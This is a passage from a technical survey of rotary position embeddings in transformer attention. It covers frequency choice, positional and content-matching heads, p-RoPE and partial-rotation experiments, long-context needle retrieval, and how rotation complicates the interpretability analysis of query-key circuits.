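$$\text{logit}(p) = |q||k|\cos\big(\theta(p-r)\big)$$

This construction is the same as the fixed-distance one, except that r depends on the query, so one head can look up any position. The target's score exceeds its neighbours' by only 1 − cos θ of the maximum. This gap is 1.8% at the fastest frequency in the experiment and less than a millionth at the slowest nonzero one, where the query and key vectors would have to be impossibly long to separate the target from its neighbours. If the pair turned more than once over the sequence, false peaks would appear.

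For retrieval, the keys have to spread around the circle so the head can tell symbols apart. With 16 symbols spaced evenly, neighbours are 22.5 degrees apart. If the pair turns further than that over the sequence, a wrong symbol at one end can match the query better than the right symbol at the other. Only three of the ten settings stay within this limit.

The researchers also prove that a purely symbolic head can't solve the index task, because swapping two earlier tokens would leave its output unchanged. A purely positional head can't solve the retrieval task if its output goes straight to the prediction. If a feed-forward network follows the head, there is an artificial exception in which the network computes the answer from the sizes of the attention weights.

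The "fast" frequencies in this experiment are slow for a language model. A pair that turns once over 8,192 tokens has a frequency of 0.00077, well inside the range that researchers have called semantic. So the experiment doesn't test pairs like pair 0 or support a general link between slow pairs and content. It fits better with Shi and colleagues' finding that their model uses a frequency band for position that makes a little over half a turn during training.

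### Accuracy at the ends and in the middle

When the frequency was too slow for the index task, accuracy was highest for answers near the ends of the sequence and lowest for those in the middle. A target at one end has close competitors on only one side, so it can get nearly twice the attention weight of a target in the middle.

The retrieval task gave the opposite curve when the frequency was too high. A query can align perfectly with the right key at only one position, so the best compromise is to align them in the middle of the sequence and let the match weaken towards both ends. In Gemma's apostrophe head, the alignment with the BOS key is a similar compromise.

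The researchers compare the U-shaped curve to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. The comparison is doubtful because that tendency appears when models search for content, a task for which the one-frequency model predicts the best results in the middle.

### Finding the last occurrence

A third task combines content and position. The symbol in the question appears at least twice, and the model must return the integer attached to its last occurrence. A model with one frequency failed at this, but a model with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair succeeded. In the construction for this task, the unrotated pair matches the symbol and the rotating pair adds cos(θp), which favours the more recent match. If both pairs have vectors of equal length, the rotating pair must turn less than 22.5 degrees over the sequence,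 or a recent wrong symbol could score higher than an older correct one.

The failure with one frequency has been shown only in experiments, and in principle a single slow pair could do both jobs. If it turns less than half the spacing between symbols, every right symbol scores higher than every wrong one, and the more recent of two right symbols scores higher than the older one. But the differences would be tiny. With 16 symbols, a match 10 tokens back would score higher than one 20 tokens back by about 0.5% of the pair's maximum contribution. A second pair helps because training can then adjust the strength of the match and the preference for recent tokens separately.

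### Matched number and letter tasks

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) let a model use any of 64 frequencies and varied the task instead. They trained a 12-layer model based on the GPT-J architecture, with one head per layer, on sequences of 17 tokens. In the number task, the model starts at the last token and moves back by the number of tokens written there. It repeats this for up to four moves until it lands on a letter, which is the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the next pair to visit. The two tasks have the same structure but differ in whether the model must count positions or match letters.

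The model solves a chain of numbers starting from its far end. In an early layer, it copies a letter to the position of any number that points to that letter. In the next layer, it copies the letter from there to any number that points to that position, and so on until the answer reaches the last token. Later layers only have to preserve the answer. The letter model passes pairs along its chains in much the same way.

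At the start of training, attention was nearly uniform, so every head had high positional and symbolic scores. Accuracy peaked only when the heads had become pure, with one score high and the other low. On the number task, which needed both kinds of head, the model learned one-hop chains first, then chains of two, three and four hops as more positional heads emerged. On the letter task, which needed only symbolic heads, the model learned all four chain lengths at almost the same time, when the last layer's head became symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues trained one model per task, so the matching timing doesn't prove that pure heads cause high accuracy.

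The symbolic label is also uncertain for the layers that only preserve the answer. If these layers attend mostly to the last token, which the test never swaps, their scores reflect only the small attention weights on the other tokens.

In the number model, the average frequency in each of the first four layers was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token. The longest chains also have four hops. From the sixth layer on, the average was about 0.005, and in the letter model it was between 0.0027 and 0.0056 in all but the first two layers. The fast averages are strong evidence that positional heads favor fast pairs. The slow averages are weaker evidence that other heads favor slow pairs, because a head that used all 64 pairs equally would average 0.011. More than half the pairs turn less than 30 degrees over 17 tokens, so a head that matches letters in such short sequences would gain little from using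 some pairs more than others.

### Longer inputs

To test longer inputs, Urrutia and colleagues added tokens at the start of the sequence, which changed neither the answer nor how to reach it. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to about 850 tokens, roughly 50 times its training length. The number model barely generalized to longer inputs.

They explain the difference by the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. For a positional head with one pair and vectors of length 1, the gap over n tokens is at most

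$$\min\big\{1-\cos\theta,\; 2\pi^2/n^2\big\}$$

The second limit comes from the same kind of argument as the earlier proof about false peaks. At some distance within n tokens, the pair must come within 2π/n of a full turn, which gives a limit of 0.068 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. For a content-matching head with letters spaced ω apart, the gap is at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ), which shrinks slowly as n grows if θ is small and stays constant if θ is zero.

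The number model's frequencies suggest a more specific reason for its failure. A pair with a frequency of 0.866 returns to within about 1 degree of its starting angle after 29 tokens. No training sequence was that long, so the model could fit its training data without suppressing the false peak at that distance.

The theory is less accurate for the letter model. Urrutia and colleagues base their prediction on eight letters and a frequency of 0.0027. With those values, a head that uses one pair would start to confuse neighbouring letters at a length of about 290 tokens. The trained model worked up to nearly three times that length, so it must combine several pairs or use slower ones.

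They also tried one-hop versions of both tasks on GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off. With 32 tokens to search, the three models scored 88 to 99% on letters and 15 to 45% on numbers. With 300 tokens, they scored 40 to 80% on letters and about 5% on numbers. These results agree with the prediction but are weak evidence about rotation, since the developers haven't published how these models encode position. The selection also favoured letters, because a model had to score at least 85% on the letter task at 16 tokens to be included, and there was no such requirement for numbers. GPT 5.5 got only 55% of the number questions right even with 12 tokens, so length doesn't fully explain its low scores on numbers.

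### p-RoPE in a language model

Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE because a single rotating pair can't match content reliably at unlimited distances. They tested it by training versions of Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, from scratch for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each version trained on either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table shows perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

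| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Fastest quarter (0.25-RoPE) | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Three quarters, spread over the full range of frequencies | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| All but the slowest quarter (0.75-RoPE) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |

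The version without rotation in the slowest quarter of frequencies did best on both datasets, but it beat ordinary RoPE by only 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that removing this rotation did no harm at this context length.

The slowest quarter includes the pairs where Oka and colleagues' formula would put the frequency band for 8,192 tokens, yet the model predicted text equally well without a rotating band.

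The results for the fastest quarter suggest that fast pairs are not essential for position. Rotating only those pairs, which all have periods under 63 tokens, recovered 83% of the difference between NoPE and full RoPE on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2. But a model that rotated every pair except those did about as well as full RoPE, so the two ranges seem able to replace each other. A head can attend to the previous token using slower pairs if its vectors are long enough, and several layers together can get some information about order from the causal mask. So although training produced previous-token heads that depend strongly on fast pairs, other solutions may be nearly as good.

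Perplexity within the training length is also a poor test of p-RoPE, because the argument for p-RoPE concerns long contexts. Barbero and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test long contexts.

### Training without the band

Shi and colleagues did test longer texts. They trained three models with 380 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. In the first, all 32 pairs rotate. In the second, only pairs 0 to 22 rotate, including the band at pairs 21 and 22. In the third, only pairs 0 to 20 rotate, which excludes the band. The test was to find a "needle", a piece of information hidden in a long text. The table shows accuracy in percent on three versions of the task, at about the training length (2K) and at twice that length (4K).

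| Rotating pairs | Number in repetitive text, 2K | 4K | Number in essays, 2K | 4K | Long identifier in essays, 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 (all) | 77.8 | 0.2 | 47.4 | 11.0 | 51.4 | 2.8 |
| 0–22 (band kept) | 99.8 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 11.8 | 45.2 | 0.0 |
| 0–20 (no band) | 99.8 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 26.6 |

The last two models differ only in whether two pairs rotate, but at 4K one fails almost completely and the other usually succeeds on the two easier versions. Their scores are almost identical on commonsense (42.5% and 42.6%) and on finding answers in real documents (30.8% and 30.2%). This comparison is the best evidence that a model can learn to depend on slow rotation in a way that hurts it on longer texts. The earlier experiment also showed this dependence, since freezing the band in a finished model damaged retrieval.

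The full model is a weak baseline, though, because models of this size make some errors that have nothing to do with length. It scored only 15.2% at finding the number hidden in essays at 1K, well within its training length, and did better at 2K. A similar model that didn't normalise its queries and keys sometimes answered this test with a word like "saltimbocca", which appeared once in the text.

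The model without the band isn't reliable on longer texts either. Shi and colleagues tested it at 15 lengths, with the needle at 11 depths. Its average accuracy was 99% at 2,560 tokens, 24% at 3,072, 83% at 4,096, 15% at 5,120 and 11% at 8,192. They suggest that the remaining pairs can still encode long distances in combination, even though the slowest completes a turn in about 1,990 tokens.

The drop at 3,072 tokens can't be due to the needle's distance alone. In nine of the eleven positions, the needle was no further from the question than in the 2,560-token tests, where the model almost never failed. The growing distance to the first token, which often serves as an attention sink, may also contribute. The scores also coincide with the rotation of the slowest pair, which makes about one and a half turns over 3,072 tokens and two and a half over 5,120, where scores are low, and about two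 over 4,096, where they recover. But the model also fails at 8,192 tokens, after about four turns, so that pair can't be the whole explanation.

### Giving position and content to different heads

Shi and colleagues conclude that removing the band only partly solves the problem, and that position should matter only locally while content matching should work at any distance. In their hybrid models, some heads use NoPE and can attend to the whole text. The others handle nearby order through linear attention, which replaces the stored keys and values with a running summary of fixed size. At 380 million parameters, these models retrieved an average of 68% of the needles between 1K and 8K. When the NoPE heads used RoPE instead, with everything else unchanged, the average fell to 22%.

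Replacing linear attention with ordinary RoPE heads that attend only to the latest 128 tokens raised the average to 90%, compared with 14% for a standard transformer. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, the version with 128-token heads scored higher than the standard transformer at finding answers in real documents (43.4% against 40.2%) but lower on commonsense questions (51.7% against 52.6%).

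### Learned frequencies

A model can also learn its frequencies during training. In the LeRoPE language models that Karypis and colleagues trained, one pair slowed until it made about half a turn over the training window, and it then dominated the effect of distance. Learning the frequencies thus produced the kind of slow positional pair that Shi and colleagues found harmful beyond the training length.

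These findings are compatible because training rewards good predictions within the window, where a pair matched to the window's length is useful, and does not penalise failure on longer texts. A model with learned frequencies could therefore predict better within its window without performing any better on longer texts. Testing LeRoPE models for needle retrieval at two and four times their training length, with and without their dominant pair, would show whether this is the case.

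### Partial rotation in released models

Developers were leaving part of each head unrotated well before p-RoPE. GPT-NeoX-20B and DeepSeek-V2 both worked this way, though Barbero and colleagues learned this only after their own experiments. The earlier developers used a practical shortcut that seemed to work, whereas Barbero and colleagues gave a reason for leaving the slowest pairs unrotated. The practice has since spread to the GLM, Nemotron and Qwen3-Next models listed earlier, among others, although Llama 3 rotates every pair.

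Gemma 4 is the clearest example of p-RoPE in a released model family. Its global layers rotate only the fastest quarter of their pairs, the same share that gave slightly worse perplexity than full RoPE in Gemma 2B. But Gemma 4 also has local layers with full RoPE, which the Gemma 2B test model lacked. In the global layers of the 31-billion-parameter version, the rotating pairs are all fast, and the other three quarters can match content at any distance. This is close to the division Shi and colleagues recommend. The Marin and Mistral models go further and remove rotation from whole layers. Shi and colleagues also mention Kimi Linear, which combines global NoPE attention with position-sensitive linear attention.

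Adoption alone is weak evidence that partial rotation improves a model, because developers change many things between versions and unrotated coordinates can also save memory. The controlled comparisons so far cover models of up to two billion parameters, and only those by Shi and colleagues include sequences longer than the training length.

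## What rotation changes in the analysis of query-key circuits

Without RoPE, a head's query-key circuit is a single matrix, W_QᵀW_K. If x is the vector of the token that attends and y the vector of an earlier token, the query is W_Q x, the key is W_K y, and the logit is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. The matrix fully determines the logit for any pair of token vectors, and an analyst can study it without running the model. RoPE inserts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the head has a different matrix for every distance.

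### A matrix for every distance

Let W_{Q,i} and W_{K,i} be the two rows of the query and key matrices that produce pair i. At distance p, the pair adds qᵀR(−pθ)k to the logit. Every rotation is a mixture of no turn and a quarter turn:

$$R(-p\theta) = \cos(\theta p)\,I - \sin(\theta p)\,J, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

I leaves a vector alone and J turns it a quarter turn counterclockwise. Writing the query and key in terms of x and y, and adding up the pairs, gives the head's matrix at distance p:

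$$M(p) = \sum_i \big[\cos(\theta_i p)\,A_i - \sin(\theta_i p)\,B_i\big], \qquad A_i = W_{Q,i}^{\top} W_{K,i}, \quad B_i = W_{Q,i}^{\top} J\, W_{K,i}$$

A is the pair's ordinary query-key product, and B is the same product with a quarter turn inserted. For a given query and key, A gives |q||k|cos φ and B gives −|q||k|sin φ, so the pair's total is again |q||k|cos(φ − θp). Any unrotated coordinates add a constant matrix. Models that normalise queries and keys also divide the result by two lengths that depend on the tokens.

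At distance zero, every sine is zero and M(0) = W_QᵀW_K, so the unrotated matrix describes only a token attending to itself. This limitation applies to Li's eigenvalue score, which uses the combined weights without a distance. In Wendler's previous-token construction, M(1) is a multiple of W_KᵀW_K, a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all real. If Li's explanation is right, the scores of previous-token heads should drop when M(1) replaces M(0).

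The unrotated matrix is a fair approximation when the pairs that contribute most to the attention score have rotated only slightly. Applying R(−pθ) − I to a vector scales its length by 2|sin(θp/2)|, so ignoring the rotation changes a pair's contribution by at most that fraction of |q||k|. For small angles, the fraction is about θp. The table shows how many of the 64 pairs in a head of dimension 128 rotate by 0.1 radians or less, which keeps the error for each pair within 10% of |q||k|.

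| Distance | Pairs within the limit, base 10,000 | Pairs within the limit, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 52 |
| 10 | 32 | 41 |
| 100 | 16 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 19 |

A 10% error can still be too large. If a rotary pair can add 40 to the scaled logit, the error can reach 4, which changes a token's attention weight relative to other tokens by a factor of about 55. The approximation is safe only if the error in the logit difference between competing keys is well below 1.

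Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses the gap between M(p) and M(0) to score whole heads without running any text:

$$\rho = \text{average over } p = 1, 2, 4, \dots, L \text{ of } \frac{\lVert M(p)-M(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert M(0)\rVert^2}$$

Here the squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, and L is the context length. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with stronger induction behaviour had lower ρ, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. This fits the idea that an induction head matches content, while an earlier head handles the positional step.

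A low ρ doesn't rule out positional attention, because ρ counts contributions that don't affect the softmax. In the earlier example with two pairs, where a slow pair added 40 to every logit, ρ at distance one is only 0.002, yet the head attends purely by position. The slow pairs examined earlier in Gemma 7B and Phi-1 also make large contributions of this kind, although Bento expects weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, to keep them small.

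### Which coordinates are arbitrary

Different weights can produce identical logits. Without RoPE, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves the logits unchanged, because the two cancel in W_QᵀW_K. For a head of dimension 128, Λ has 16,384 entries that training can set freely, so the individual coordinates of a query or key have no meaning of their own.

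With RoPE, the rotation stands between Λᵀ and its inverse. They cancel only if S = Λᵀ commutes with the rotation at every distance (assuming that the weight matrices have full rank). Take the 2×2 block of S that links pairs i and j. It has to satisfy

$$R(-\theta_i p)\,S_{ij}\,R(\theta_j p) = S_{ij} \quad \text{for every } p$$

The entries on the left are sums of sines and cosines of (θᵢ + θⱼ)p and (θᵢ − θⱼ)p. If the two frequencies differ, these terms average to zero over all distances. The right side is constant, so the block must be zero, which means different pairs cannot mix. Within one pair, the same averaging leaves only a multiple of I plus a multiple of J, which is a rotation combined with a scaling.

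Within each pair of dimensions, rotating the query and key by the same angle leaves the attention scores unchanged, as does multiplying the query by a number and dividing the key by the same number. A head with 64 pairs therefore has 64 free angles and 64 free scales. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) extends this analysis to whole layers with a theorem about when two sets of heads compute the same function, and derives the RoPE case from it.

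The query-key angle φ in a pair and the product |q||k| are safe to compare between heads because these changes don't affect them. A query's direction or length alone is not safe to compare. For example, making every key in pair 0 ten times longer and every query in it ten times shorter would completely change a map of key lengths but leave attention the same. Weight decay discourages such lopsided scalings, because the sum of the squared query and key weights is smallest when the two are equally large. Published maps of length are therefore not arbitrary, but the product is safe to compare even without weight decay.

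Some comparisons within a pair are also valid, because the rotation and scaling preserve the angle between two tokens' queries and the ratio of their lengths. Heads that share keys must also share the rotation and scaling, so their queries can be compared directly, as Barbero and colleagues did for four heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

Unrotated coordinates have more freedom than rotated ones because they all have frequency zero. In Phi-1, any invertible matrix can mix the 32 unrotated coordinates of a head, so only their total dot product is meaningful. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, even with RoPE, cosine similarities computed across a head's full queries or keys can change when the weights change in ways that don't affect the model.

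A head's query and key weights can be changed together in ways that leave the model's output the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down changes the size of their gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient can change even though the model's output doesn't. In quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, *FPTQuant* (2025) merges transforms of this kind into the query and key weights. *GaugeQuant* (2026) doesn't use the per-pair rotations because there are too few of them to suppress outliers.

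Without rotation, adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's logits equally, so the attention weights after softmax don't change. RoPE makes the added vector's contribution to each logit vary with the distance between query and key. A learned key bias, like Qwen2.5's, can therefore make a head prefer particular distances.

### Reading one head

Since φ and |q||k| don't depend on the choice of coordinates, an analyst can use them to read a head's target distance:

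1. Split each query's logits by pair.
2. In each pair, subtract the average over that query's keys, because softmax ignores it. Set aside the pairs that have little variation left.
3. Plot φ against frequency for the other pairs. A head aimed at distance r has φ = rθ, so the points lie on a line through the origin with slope r, once any missing full turns have been added.
4. Stop the pairs from rotating, one at a time, and check that attention changes as the line predicts.

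Here is an invented head with three pairs and a context of 100 tokens. Every token has the same query and the same key.

| Pair | Frequency | Largest possible contribution to the scaled logit | Measured φ in radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 6 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 12 | 0.90 |
| Slow | 0.001 | 30 | 4.00 |

Over the nearest 15 tokens, the slow pair's contribution changes only from −19.6 to −19.9, so the analysis can start with the medium and fast pairs. A line through their two measured points has a slope of 2.0, which would suggest that the head attends two tokens back if the line passed through the origin. It misses the origin by 0.7 radians, which suggests that at least one angle is missing a full turn.

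Angles are known only up to multiples of 2π. The fast pair's angle of 2.72 could equally be 9.00 or 15.28, so it allows targets at 2.7, 9.0, 15.3 and so on, every 6.3 tokens. The medium pair allows 9.0 and 71.8, which the fast pair also allows, so the angles alone don't determine which is the target.

This difficulty affects the head as well as the analyst. Between distances 9 and 72, the fast pair makes almost exactly ten turns and the medium pair almost exactly one, so both contribute nearly as much to the attention score at 72 as at 9. The table shows each distance's attention weight as a percentage of the weight at distance 9, first for the intact head and then with one pair frozen.

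| Distance | Intact | Fast pair frozen | Medium pair frozen | Slow pair frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 14% | 90% | 10% |
| 8 | 6% | 96% | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 8% | 11% | 69% | 10% |
| 72 | 23% | 25% | 23% | 92% |

Freezing the fast pair blurs the peak at distance 9, and freezing the medium pair produces competing peaks at 3 and 15. The slow pair suppresses the false peak at 72, even though it looked like a constant. Its angle doesn't fit the line (4 radians at frequency 0.001 would mean a target 4,000 tokens back), but it does fit Jonasson's definition of an offset feature. Step 2 therefore needs to be repeated over the whole context before any pair is permanently discarded.

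Real heads have more pairs, which makes the turns easier to count. With 64 pairs and base 10,000, the angles in pairs 0 and 1 differ by 0.13r radians, which is less than half a turn for targets up to about 23 tokens back. One can therefore follow the line from the slow pairs to the fast ones without losing count of the turns, but only if the pairs along the way have stable angles. In a content-matching head, φ changes with the tokens, so there may be no line.

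### A start-token head in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, split a head's logits by pair to explain a prediction about proteins. The model, ESM2-8M, predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein, reading the sequence in both directions. Proteins usually begin with methionine, and the model nearly always predicts methionine when the first amino acid is hidden. Head 8 in the sixth and last layer contributes most to this prediction. It attends almost entirely to the start token and copies a signal from it that favours methionine.

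The head has eight rotary pairs. Jedryszek and Crook compared its logit for the start token when the hidden amino acid came first and when it came ten places later. In pair 0, the query's length fell from 1.14 to 0.15, and its cosine with the start token's key fell from about 0.8 to near zero. In pairs 1, 2 and 6, the lengths changed little, but the cosines changed sign. Rotation can't alter a vector's length, so the drop in the query's length in pair 0 must come from earlier layers.

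Over all the pairs, they attribute 39% of the drop in the logit to length and 61% to direction, averaging the results from using each of the two queries as the reference. The split is much less certain than these figures suggest, because the length share ranges from 15% to 62% depending on which query is used. In pair 0, for example, the later query is almost at right angles to the key, so a change in length has almost no effect on the logit measured along that query, but it accounts for most of the drop measured along the first query.

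The direction share doesn't measure rotation either. A shift of ten positions rotates pair 0 by 10 radians, equivalent to 213 degrees. If the vectors had otherwise kept their directions, this would have lowered the average cosine from 0.8 to −0.35 or less, rather than to near zero. The query's direction before rotation must therefore have changed as well.

Their swapping experiment separates the two influences better. They took runs in which the hidden amino acid was inside the protein and gave the head parts of the query from the first position:

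| Content of the query | Rotation of the query | Runs that predicted methionine |
|---|---|---|
| First position | Inside the protein | 34% |
| Inside the protein | First position | 1% |
| First position | First position | 93% |

The content matters more than the rotation, but the head works reliably only with both. A more direct test of pair 0 was to rotate the head's queries as if they were up to 50 positions later in the sequence. Methionine's lead over the strongest alternative rose and fell about every 6 tokens, which matches pair 0's period of 6.3.

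Shifting the rotation like this is a useful addition to freezing because it shows that a wrong rotation turns the query away from the start token's key. Removing the rotation at the hidden position in any single layer left the methionine prediction intact, so that test alone might suggest that rotation is irrelevant to the prediction. Rotation also affected the small circuit that Jedryszek and Crook isolated as the source of the prediction. At internal positions, the isolated circuit predicted methionine 41% of the time with rotation and always without it.

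### Features that interact at a distance

Much current work on attention describes token vectors as sums of features, directions that each represent a recognisable property, such as being a first name. The logit is then a sum over pairs, each made of one query-side feature and one key-side feature. In a model without RoPE, each pair has a fixed strength in each head. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculated these strengths for three layers of GPT-2 small, which doesn't use RoPE. Each layer had about 69 million strengths, and the attention patterns remained accurate with only 25,000 to 51,000 of them.

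With RoPE, the strength of the interaction between two features depends on the distance between their tokens. Features u and v contribute uᵀM(p)v to the attention score at distance p, and describing this function of p takes two numbers per rotary pair, up to 128 in a head with 64 pairs. With RoPE, interactions also depend on distance in methods that divide the weights into pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), for example, breaks the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces and describes attention through interactions between query pieces and key pieces.

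Anthropic's researchers have mostly set this complication aside. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use W_QᵀW_K to explain why heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend where they do. In a footnote, they acknowledge that rotary embeddings make the matrix depend on position and say the method can be extended. In one example, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". They identify features that match names and titles, but leave open how position would guide attention if several titled names came before. M(p) could help answer that, since it gives a separate strength for each candidate's distance.

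*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, treats the score as one fixed product too and doesn't discuss rotation. In one head, a country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with the keys of other cities. Anthropic hasn't published how this model encodes position. If it uses RoPE and the vectors come from before rotation, the cosines describe a query and key at distance zero. Rescaling the pairs could also change the size of the cosine, but not its sign.

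The behavioural test is stronger evidence. In 185 sentences that each listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The cities appeared at various distances before the country's name, so the preference must hold at least over the length of a sentence.

Rotation may also partly explain why Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, had trouble reproducing attention patterns with few features. They used matched query and key features, each reduced to a single number per token, and suspected that such simple features were inadequate. If the inputs are rotated vectors, even one rotary pair is too complex for a feature of this kind, because its contribution contains cos(mθ − nθ), which equals cos(mθ)cos(nθ) + sin(mθ)sin(nθ), a sum of two products.

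Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep one matrix per head by moving the rotation into a position-dependent transformation, which they apply to each token's vector before it reaches W_QᵀW_K. The logits are exact as long as the weight matrices have full rank, and one decomposition of the matrix then works for every distance. However, the same word at two positions becomes two different inputs, so a direction in the matrix no longer corresponds to one fixed direction in the original token vectors.

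Rotation may make the results harder to interpret. Franco and colleagues could describe in words 63% of the signals they found in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 uses no rotation, Pythia rotates a quarter of each head's dimensions and Gemma 2 rotates all of them, so the pattern is consistent with rotation making signals harder to describe. But the models also differ in size and training, and three models are too few to separate these causes.

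### What the logits leave out

Analysing a head through its average query and key can miss the tokens that matter most, such as the two attention sinks in the Phi-1 head that Jonasson analysed. Averages can also mislead when a head attends in several different patterns. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends between the two parts of a year such as 1776, between parts of long words, and from one line break to the previous one. The parts of a year are always one token apart, but the distance between line breaks varies, so a single query-key angle per rotary pair probably could not describe both patterns.

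Looking only at the words at the two positions can also mislead. In a text about Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector for "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. Someone who saw only the words might well have thought that the attention depended on position.

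Attention also doesn't show what a head writes, which is determined by the value and output matrices. *RoVE* (2026) points out that under RoPE these still combine into one fixed matrix, so existing methods for studying a head's output need no change. The protein model shows why one has to look at both a head's attention and its output. On an attention map, its start-token head looks just like a head attending to an attention sink, but blocking only its attention to the start token damaged the methionine prediction almost as much as removing the whole head.
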